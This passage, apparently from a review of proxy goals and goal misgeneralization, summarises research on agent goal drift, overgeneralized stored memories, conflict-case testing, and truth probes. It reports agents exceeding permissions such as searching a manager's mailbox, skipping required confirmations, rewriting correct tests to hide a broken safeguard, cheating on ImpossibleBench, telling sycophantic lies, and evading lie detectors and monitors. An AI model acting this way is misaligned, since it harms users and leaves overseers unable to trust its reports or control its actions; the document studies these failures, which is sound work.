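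The possibility that the direction never tracked factuality is harder to rule out. Adding opposite day to the training data excludes one proxy, the expected answer, but leaves others. For example, the direction might track what the current speaker believes is true. Someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers, so this concept agrees with factuality in all of the training data. The two differ only when the speaker sincerely believes in chakras. Such a direction would also swing back and forth during an argument, so this explanation is compatible with role-play. The added evaluation exchange lowered the margin for generic questions, yet the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly, which is another sign that the margin can change without a matching change in the answers.

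Context also rotates these directions more generally. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared the direction of the difference between a model's activations for true and false responses to a statement, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. In four models, the two directions were almost at right angles in the early layers and became more similar in the middle ones, but never became identical. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training rotated the direction more than passages that agreed with it. A direction fitted without context is therefore least reliable when a conversation contradicts what the model learned in training.

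Of the three explanations, a lasting change of belief fits the evidence least well. Either or both of the others may be true. In any case, the meaning of a fixed direction depends on the conversation, which matters to anyone who uses such a direction to control a model. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction to the activations just before the model's answer, then pushed the activations along it. With no earlier text, the push made "yes" more likely on the chakra questions, but after the chakra conversation it made "no" more likely. On the consciousness questions, the push had a similar effect before and after the conversation.

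### Goal drift over long tasks

Language models increasingly work as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. An agent's goal usually comes from its system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of the context. As the agent works, its actions and their results are added to the context after those instructions. Goal drift is a departure from the original goal during such a task.

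Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the two goals required buying different stocks. The agent then received news reports and emails that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal but never ordered it to change. The drift score is how far the fraction of the budget in the right investments falls below its level in a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gives a score of 0.2.

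All four models drifted when given a plain statement of the goal. Their scores were 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the models that the stated goal was their only one, and to ignore the other completely, significantly reduced drift in every case.

Even this instruction was not enough in another test, where the agent first pursued profit as a temporary step and then had to return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of 16 steps. In 240 runs, some of which had temporary phases of more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch. Agents were generally worse at selling their old shares than at buying the right new ones.

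Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the instructions caused the drift by replacing the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same total length. Drift was much lower in most cases. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless sentences, and drift rose as these accumulated. This suggests that agents continue the pattern of their earlier replies, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. Continuing earlier behavior is a good proxy for pursuing the assigned goal as long as the goal stays the same, but the two conflict when the goal changes.

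These models date from 2024, and later ones resist direct pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment test with seven newer models or variants, and all of them showed almost no drift over 30 steps. Their score describes the agent's current holdings, so an agent can recover:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right investments − wrong investments) / total budget.

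An agent with 70% of its budget in the right shares, 20% in the wrong ones and 10% unspent scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had each newer model take over from there. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept drifting. The versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. When the models took over after a 32-step temporary phase instead, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Most of the others put new money into the right shares but kept the old shares.

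An agent's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps and then edited the system prompt to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. The edit was not mentioned in the conversation, so the first two models may simply have missed it.

The models that best followed the system prompt were also not always the best at resisting drift. When a user's message contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than Gemini did, although it was worse at switching goals. Drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, nearly all the models recovered after taking over from a drifting agent. This may be because sorting a queue is simpler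 than managing investments.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two failures that a single drift score combines. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the later context. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the model no longer connects it to the things it applies to. The investment agents always had their instructions in context, and many could still name the right goal, so forgetting the goal cannot explain most of their drift.

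Some agents may depart from an instruction because it conflicts with values they learned in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. In one version, the rule put speed ahead of security, while comments in the code argued for security. GPT-5 mini broke the rule in none of its ten runs at first and in all of them by the ninth task. It drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed. The score measures departure from instructions rather than harm, and some people would prefer an agent that refuses to skip a security check. More worryingly, Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from a rule that protected users' privacy.

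*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses "authorization drift" to describe agents that exceed their permissions in pursuit of the user's goal, for example by searching a manager's mailbox to improve a routine email. The most capable of the 13 models tested exceeded their permissions in 43% to 61% of runs, on tasks designed to offer a tempting shortcut. Most of these violations came from collecting too much data near the start of the task, so despite the name, a long context is not needed to explain them.

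### Overgeneralizing from stored memories

Many agents now keep notes between sessions, so a conversation can affect their behaviour long after it ends. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when these notes come from harmless sessions. In one experiment, agents did minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and the user told them to stop asking for confirmation. One agent then noted that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

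"Skip confirmation for this chore" is the target here, and "skip confirmation" is the proxy. Liang and colleagues describe the difference in terms of scope. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the lesson of the original session H is justified, and sc(m) the situations that the memory m covers. If sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H), the agent overgeneralized when it wrote the memory. An agent can also overgeneralize when it reads a memory, by applying it outside sc(m). A raw transcript of the session keeps the original scope, so any harm it causes must arise when the agent reads it.

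The researchers then started new sessions with high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a company sends its payments. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. Raw transcripts also raised the rates, to between 10% and 60%, but usually by less than notes did. A language model judged 93% of the notes to be broader than what the user had said. However, a note's breadth did not consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely, so checking notes for broad wording would not be enough.

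Other notes came from users who wanted kindness after a painful event, users who had been harmed by uncritical feedback, and repairs to software tests that really were out of date. The table gives some of the largest effects and two smaller ones.

| Source of the notes | Later behaviour | Model | Without memory | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for kindness | Misses errors in the user's mathematics | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 29.3% |
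| Request for kindness | Prefers the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| Harm from uncritical feedback | Finds flaws in sound arguments | Opus 4.7 | about 1% | 60% |
| Repairs to outdated tests | Hides a broken safeguard by changing a correct test | Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 82.3% |
| Repairs to outdated tests | Cheats on ImpossibleBench | Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
| Repairs to outdated tests | Cheats on ImpossibleBench | Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

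In the safeguard test, Sonnet 5's rate stayed at 0.8% with raw transcripts of the repair sessions, so the damage came from turning those sessions into a general rule. The agents usually rewrote the correct test to expect the faulty result, as they had rightly done with the outdated tests. One rewritten test required that an unknown user be able to delete data.

ImpossibleBench is a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. In both the Sonnet and Opus families, the newer model was more affected by its notes. The notes raised cheating by 4 percentage points in Sonnet 4.6 and 16 in Sonnet 5, and by 19 in Opus 4.7 and 45 in Opus 4.8. They hardly changed cheating in Fable 5, the strongest model in this comparison, but they did affect how it judged arguments. After sessions with users who had complained of uncritical feedback, it reported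 flaws in 53.9% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without memory.

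## Testing behaviour where the target and the proxy disagree

The experiments on stored memories worked because the researchers had a particular wrong rule in mind, such as "skip confirmation", and gave agents tasks where following it was a mistake. Most tests for a proxy work this way. The procedure has four steps:

1. Name the target and one or more candidate proxies.
2. Build conflict cases for each proxy.
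3. Check that the model is able to do what the target requires in those cases.
4. Sort the responses into target-following, proxy-following and neither.

If there are several candidate proxies, some test cases must also distinguish between them. Langosco and colleagues needed an end wall that the agent could walk through, because "move right" and "go to the wall" produce the same behaviour when the wall is solid.

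### A worked example

Suppose a language model sorts complaints into "urgent", "routine" and "unclear". Nearly all the urgent complaints in its training data were long, so its designers suspect that the model judges urgency by length. They write 100 short, urgent complaints, such as a one-line report of a gas smell, and 100 long, routine ones. The model's answers match length in 150 cases, match urgency in 30, and are "unclear" in the other 20.

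The proxy rate is 150/200, or 75%. Its standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), about 0.031, so the 95% interval is about 69% to 81%. This assumes the cases are independent. If the designers had written only ten complaints and reworded each one 20 times, and the model treated all rewordings alike, they would effectively have ten cases and the interval would be more than four times as wide.

Now suppose that the same 200 complaints are part of an ordinary test set of 10,000.

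| Group | Complaints | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and urgent | 4,900 | 4,802 | 98% |
| Short and routine | 4,900 | 4,802 | 98% |
| Short and urgent | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Long and routine | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,634 | 96.3% |

A model that went by urgency and got 2% of cases wrong in every group would score 98%, less than two points higher. Few people would suspect from that difference that a model had learned the wrong concept.

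### Lost ability or a wrong goal

A model may get a conflict case wrong only because it can't do the task. The designers could check this with complaints that are all of medium length. If the model sorts these correctly, it can recognise urgency, and length is a more likely reason for its mistakes on short urgent complaints.

ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), the set of coding tasks on which stored notes made some agents cheat more, has a similar control. Its tasks come from two existing benchmarks, but a language model altered the unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code gives the right output. For example, an altered test might expect 5 where the instructions imply 4. Following the instructions is the target and passing the tests is the proxy. The control is the models' scores on the original tasks, which measure how capable the models are.

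When one expected value in the tests was changed, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing real software projects, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, which are self-contained programming problems. Every pass counts as cheating, so nobody has to do the difficult work of judging the code. When Zhong and colleagues had language models look for the cheating, the models caught 86% to 89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

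A failure is harder to interpret. The model may have followed the instructions, tried to cheat without success, or been unable to write the program. More capable models generally cheated more, so a weak model's low cheating rate is not good evidence that it has the right goal.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal way to distinguish the two kinds of failure. They compared the probability of an agent's path if it were pursuing some goal with its probability under an arbitrary rule for choosing moves. In a small grid world, an agent that always went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as an agent that found the goal wherever it was. An agent that had memorised one route, and moved at random when it started elsewhere, scored 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

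Success rates can also mislead without a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that ran past coins still collected them in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected them in 55.50%.

### Faulty cases and forced choices

The conflict cases need testing too. Zhong and colleagues ran the known correct solution and an empty one against each altered SWE-bench test. They discarded any alteration that either solution passed, which removed 8.8% of one type and 3.4% of the other. But a test file that does not run fails every solution, so this check would miss it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later excluded 54 of 348 tasks of one type and 66 of 348 of the other because the alteration had broken the test file. An agent that did not repair such a file would have failed the task and been counted as honest.

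The choice of permitted answers can change the result even when the cases are sound. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, re-examined the pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. When convolutional networks could use all their labels, they named the shape in 4% of pictures and the texture in 21%, so roughly three quarters of their answers were neither. The usual method considers only a small set of labels, which raises the figures to 20% and 30%. It then scores shape preference as

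shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

This gives 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted set, for the same networks and pictures.

The score also ignores answers that match neither the target nor the proxy. Kim and colleagues point out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. In the complaint example, 150 proxy answers and 30 target answers give a proxy share of 83%, but so would 15 proxy answers, 3 target answers and 182 answers of "unclear". Reporting all three counts avoids this problem.

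Many of the pictures may not contain a recognisable conflict. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Language models' behaviour also depends on which answers they are allowed to give. When Zhong and colleagues let models flag a faulty task and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Prompt wording had an even larger effect on LiveCodeBench, where stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. These prompts made no significant difference to scores on the original tasks, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the effect.

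The loosest prompt told models both to follow the instructions and to pass all the tests, so the target was unclear. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt didn't tell them to pass. A proxy rate therefore describes a model under a particular prompt, and the designers should test the prompts they intend to use.

### Groups, pairs and costs

Worst-group accuracy divides the test cases into groups and reports the lowest accuracy in any of them:

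worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of Pr[ f(x) = y | x in g ].

In the complaint example, worst-group accuracy is 5%, while accuracy on all the conflict cases together is 15%. The 5% comes from short urgent complaints, where a mistake probably does the most harm. To calculate worst-group accuracy, someone must have recorded the feature that defines the groups, so, as with a conflict test, someone must already suspect the proxy. The measure is also biased downwards when the groups are small. If a model is 90% accurate in each of ten groups, and each group has 20 test cases, the lowest of the ten measured accuracies will be about 79% on average.

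A more gradual test varies how often the proxy and target agree. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, do this for classifiers that may learn where a text came from. For example, a program that looks for mentions of drug abuse in medical notes may learn to recognise the hospital, if one hospital contributed notes mainly from high-risk patients. Their software resamples the data to set the strength of this link, which they measure as

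log α = log [ P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) / P(Y = 1 | Z = 0) ],

where Y = 1 means that the note mentions drug abuse and Z is the hospital. If 60% of one hospital's notes mention it and 20% of the other's do, log α is log 3, or about 1.1. It is 0 when the rates are equal and −1.1 when they are reversed. If accuracy falls steadily as the link weakens and reverses, the classifier is probably using the hospital.

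Matched pairs allow a closer look at single cases. The designers of the complaint sorter could double the length of a complaint without adding anything of substance. If the answer changes, length influenced it, and they don't need to know the correct answer to see this. Similarly, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a mouse in 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point but a different cheese position in each. The results show where the mouse will and won't fetch the cheese.

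None of these measures takes account of how costly a mistake is. Regret does. It is the gap between the best return that any policy could achieve in a level and the return that the agent's policy π achieves:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

If the best possible return in a maze is 0.9 and the mouse gets 0.2, its regret is 0.7. Some of the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used for testing had no solution, and regret in those is zero because no policy could have done better. But a mouse stuck against a wall has the same regret as one sitting in the wrong corner, so they also measured how well the agents did on the proxy goal.

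When the best possible return in a level is unknown, one substitute is the highest return the agent has achieved there. A mouse that has never reached the cheese would then have an estimated regret of zero, even though its true regret is highest in that case.

### Disagreement between random seeds

Training the same model several times with different random seeds can reveal a problem before anyone has identified a proxy. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) made this a general test. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out training data, even though they may behave differently elsewhere.

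One of their illustrations is the start of an epidemic, when infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Growth is 0.2 per day with β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit early case counts equally well. In the standard epidemic model, however, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and less than 5% with the second.

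D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. The networks' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, compared with 2.4 points on heavily pixelated pictures. Pairs of networks disagreed on 16% of ImageNet pictures and on 51% of pictures in ObjectNet, a collection that varies the setting and arrangement of familiar objects.

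Not all of that increase reflects different concepts. ObjectNet covers fewer classes than ImageNet, and the networks already disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet pictures from those classes. They were also right on only 26% of ObjectNet pictures, and two networks that are both wrong can easily give different answers.

Their experiment with the language model BERT shows that versions trained with different random seeds can get nearly the same test score but differ in how much they rely on a proxy. They produced 100 versions by training BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuning each result 20 times. The task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences that mention someone's profession. A model can do this using the meaning of the sentence or a proxy, the association between gender and jobs. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation between a version's gender associations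 and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

Disagreement between two models also gives a lower limit on their average error without any labels. When two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least their disagreement rate. A disagreement of 51% means an average error of at least 25.5%. The true average error on ObjectNet was 74%, so the limit can be far below the true error.

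Agreement between retrained models is much weaker evidence. Langosco and colleagues found the same misplaced goals across several seeds, so agents can agree and still all run past the coin. D'Amour and colleagues call a set of retrained models a conservative indicator because it covers only some of the solutions that training could find.

Later work shows that the learned rule can also vary within a single training run. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) studied language models that could learn either a rule based on sentence structure or one based on word order. Accuracy on familiar data was stable and similar for every seed. On unfamiliar data, some runs settled on one rule while others kept switching between the two, so the rule those runs ended with depended on when training stopped.

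The evidence from general language training is more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of models with up to 410 million parameters and found them highly consistent apart from some outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models with different seeds first become more alike in their word predictions and then diverge. Larger models slowly converge again, but smaller ones never do. However, these comparisons average over so much text that a few conflict cases would hardly affect the result. Seeds also matter later in training. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy between five seeds on several standard language tasks.

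### Monitoring without labels

Operators of a deployed model often don't know the correct answers, but they can still check whether new inputs resemble the old ones. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that does this for models that classify the rows of a table. These models receive labelled rows as context and label new ones without further training.

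The monitor briefly fine-tunes the last part of the model to change its answers on the new batch while keeping it correct on a set of familiar labelled rows. If the batch is also familiar, changing the answers on it worsens the answers on the labelled rows. If fine-tuning achieves both, the batch is probably different, and the monitor raises an alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues then swapped the correct labels in test batches and left the inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points across ten datasets. On nine of them, the monitor's detection score stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift value, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exception was a dataset where the sampling had also slightly changed the inputs. No monitor that uses only inputs can detect a change in the labels alone, because the inputs come from the same distribution before and after the swap.

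That experiment changed the true relation between inputs and labels, as when Kate's interests changed. When the target stays fixed and a proxy begins to fail, the inputs change, so a monitor has something to detect. Nguyen and colleagues also tested Waterbirds, a set of pictures that usually show water birds over water and land birds over land. A shift towards birds on the unusual background lowered accuracy by 11.6 points. The monitor detected the shift in 99% of batches with one model but only 46% with another.

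Even a correct alarm shows only that the inputs are unfamiliar. Two classifiers might receive the same unfamiliar pictures, one relying on the bird and the other on the background, and only the second would make more errors. The monitor also raised an alarm on nearly every shifted batch of bank marketing data, where accuracy fell by only 4.4 points. The harm depends on how many of the new inputs the model gets wrong, and measuring that requires labels.

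The model's confidence is an imperfect substitute. When Nguyen and colleagues required a fall in confidence before raising an alarm, the share of harmless batches that correctly triggered no alarm rose from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful ones fell from 80% to 77%. They warn that an overconfident model would suppress true alarms. This is a particular danger with proxies, because a complaint sorter that relies on length may be fully confident about a very short complaint. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, also criticise detectors that treat uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliar inputs, and argue that larger models and more data do not solve the problem.

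A monitor's alarm is still useful if someone can act on it. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies agents that stop in unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do, so that the expert can supply the information the monitor lacks.

### Searching for proxies nobody has named

A conflict test's main weakness is that it only covers the proxies its designers thought of. If a model follows the suspected proxy in none of 200 cases, the designers can be 95% confident that it does so in less than about 1.5% of such cases, but they have learned very little about any other proxy. For example, many of the maze agents that seemed to prefer colour to shape turned out to rely on a single colour channel, a proxy the original test did not cover.

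Automation helps more with writing cases than with finding proxies. The language model that altered the tests for ImpossibleBench could produce hundreds of conflicts, but Zhong and colleagues had already chosen to make the tests conflict with the instructions.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched more broadly in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in conversations, then had language models write requests in which the two values in a pair conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs.

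Twelve models answered each request. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers ranked requests by the standard deviation of these scores. If half the answers scored 1 and half scored 4, the standard deviation would be 1.5, the researchers' threshold for strong disagreement. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the roughly 300,000 requests.

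Disagreement of this kind does not always indicate a proxy, because the target itself may be unsettled, as it was for the furred red egg. Zhang and colleagues used three language models to judge whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published rules for them. The judges found fault with all five models on 1.1% of random requests, but on 5.1% of those where the five disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues trace many of these failures to contradictions and ambiguities in the rules. The judges also agreed only moderately with each other.

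Where a reliable reward exists, testers can search for high regret instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this during training, without needing to know the proxy in advance. Comparing models requires no reward, but like comparing seeds, it can miss a proxy that all the models share. Models from different companies may share one because they learn from much of the same text and from similar human ratings. If all twelve models follow it, they give similar answers and the request ranks near the bottom.

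## Measuring concepts inside the model

Researchers can also look for a concept in a model's activations by finding a direction that separates examples with the concept from examples without it.

### Finding a direction and using it

The simplest method is the *difference in means*. If μ₁ is the average activation for examples with the concept and μ₀ the average for examples without it, the direction is

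v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖.

Logistic regression instead learns weights w and a constant b so that 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))) predicts the label of activations h as well as possible. The concept direction is w, scaled to length 1.

To measure the concept in new activations, researchers compute the coefficient α = v·h. To intervene on it, they replace that coefficient with another value α′ while the model is running:

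h′ = h + (α′ − α)v.

Raising the coefficient of a refusal direction, for example, can make a model refuse a harmless request.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if a sentence's subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, and the second is 3 if the sentence is complex and 0 if it is simple. In training, 95% of plural subjects are in complex sentences and 95% of singular ones are in simple sentences. The difference in means is then (1, 2.7). Along this direction, a singular subject in a complex sentence scores 8.1 and a plural subject in a simple one scores 1, so the probe mostly detects complexity. It is right 95% of the time in training, but only 5% if the correlation between number and complexity reverses. Logistic regression would learn to use only the first number, at least when the activations have no noise.

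In other cases, logistic regression gives the less natural direction. Suppose truth adds 1 to the first number, while sentence length adds the same amount to both. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the effect of length, so logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1). This classifies well, but pushing activations along it also changes the second number, which truth does not affect. The difference in means gives (1, 0). *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses a similar example to argue for the difference in means.

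Both methods learn from labelled examples, so a probe can learn a proxy instead of the concept it is meant to detect, just as the network can when it learns its task.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Truth probes are the best-studied example. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and tested them on topics left out of training. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The probes classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing.

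Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that such a feature might be the association between words. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so a probe that detects association will classify both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" as true. In their statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text, but in the negated statements the correlation was −0.63. A probe that detected only association would have scored about 18% on Levinstein and Herrmann's negations, so theirs had probably learned a mixture of association and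 something else.

Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred better when they were trained on statements together with their opposites, and when the models were larger. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified over 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary.

They also added the direction to the activations for false statements and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-in-means direction fitted on statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, while a logistic regression direction fitted on the same data scored 0.33, although the two had similar accuracy as probes.

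Even a direction fitted on likely and unlikely text, with no factual statements, scored 0.70 at steering. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", because all their statements were uncontroversial.

### Looking for knowledge without labels

Labels are a problem if the aim is to discover what a model knows and people do not. Contrast-consistent search, a method developed by Collin Burns and colleagues, avoids them. It takes a question q followed by "yes" (x⁺) and by "no" (x⁻), and trains a probe p to minimise

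[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second discourages the probe from giving both a probability of one half.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes/no feature of the questions can bring this loss to zero. For example, let f(q) be 1 if the question mentions a cat and 0 otherwise, and set p(x⁺) = f(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − f(q). The first term is zero because the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero because one of them is always 0. Like the maze theorem, this proof identifies possible solutions but doesn't establish which one training will find.

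Their experiments suggest that the probes learn whichever feature is most prominent. They asked Chinchilla-70B, a language model, about the sentiment of film reviews, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, and many identified which word had been added with perfect accuracy. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. This resembles the human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude instead of what is true.

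*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that accuracy alone is not enough to identify a model's beliefs, which should also be reasonably consistent with each other. The contrast-consistent search result shows that one form of consistency is not enough either.

### How far newer truth probes transfer

Later results conflict on whether models have a general representation of truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes transferred better to negated statements in more capable models. They failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes across seven datasets and found that their directions were mostly at right angles to each other, and that transfer depended on how similar the tasks were.

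*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that both can be right, because a model may have some directions that track truth generally and others that track it in only one domain. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) transferred well to the others. They mostly failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its own answer for one suggested by a user who claimed expertise. Their ranking score on these lies was around 0.55, barely better than chance.

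The probes also failed when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies in this case because they went against the instruction. Like opposite day, this setup separates literal truth from the expected answer.

A single probe trained on all the domains did well in every one. This shows that a generally useful direction exists, but not that the model has a single general concept of truth. Ying and colleagues suggest that the direction may be a sum of several narrower ones. In a smaller Llama model, pushing along most of the narrow directions slightly favoured correct answers, while pushing along the general direction slightly favoured incorrect ones.

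They could predict transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from a measure of similarity between two probes, w_A and w_B:

w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)],

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. Since they had fitted w_B to data of the same kind, the result mostly means that a probe transfers when it agrees with one that already works. Applying the measure to a new domain therefore requires labels from that domain.

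Further training can also change these directions. Probes trained on factual statements scored 0.74 at ranking sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the versions trained as chat assistants. A probe fitted before chat training may therefore work less well after it.

Lie detectors have a similar weakness. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors on 31 open models induced to lie by prompts, and all four worked better on more capable models. But the three that relied on activations or word probabilities did much worse on 13 models that had learned to lie through training. The fourth, a judge that read the models' written reasoning, still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning.

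Even a perfect truth probe would not detect all deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. Falsehood is only a proxy for deception, and the two conflict when a true statement is misleading.

Researchers can remove some of these proxies in advance. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) balances the training labels so that an answer by itself doesn't indicate whether it is correct. Like a conflict test, this covers only the proxies researchers have thought of.

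### A shared direction with local corrections

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi et al., 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a direction may fail in a new environment. The direction may track a feature that correlates with the concept only in the training environments, as complexity did in the example above. Or the model may encode the concept differently in each environment, so that harmfulness in a direct request has a different direction from harmfulness in a role-play. Keeping only what all environments share helps with the first problem, but it discards part of the concept in the second case.

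Their method, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), learns a shared vector w₀ and a vector w_z for each environment z. It then removes the part of w_z that is parallel to w₀, leaving a residual:

r_z = w_z − (w₀·w_z / ‖w₀‖²) w₀.

If w₀ = (1, 0) and w_z = (3, 4), the residual is (0, 4). After scaling w₀ and r_z to length 1, CARE can score activations in two ways:

- shared score: s = w₀·h + b_s
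- combined score: c = w₀·h + r_z·h + b_c

The shared score works in any environment, while the combined score requires knowing which environment an example comes from. Training minimises

λ_joint L_joint + λ_env L_env + λ_R Ω.

L_joint is the classification loss of the combined score. L_env is the loss when the residual alone predicts the label, which keeps the residuals informative. The optional penalty Ω encourages the shared score to work equally well in every environment, for instance by penalising the variance of its loss across environments. On validation data, the shared score's average accuracy was 79.4% with L_joint alone, 52.2% with L_env alone, and 83.5% with both.

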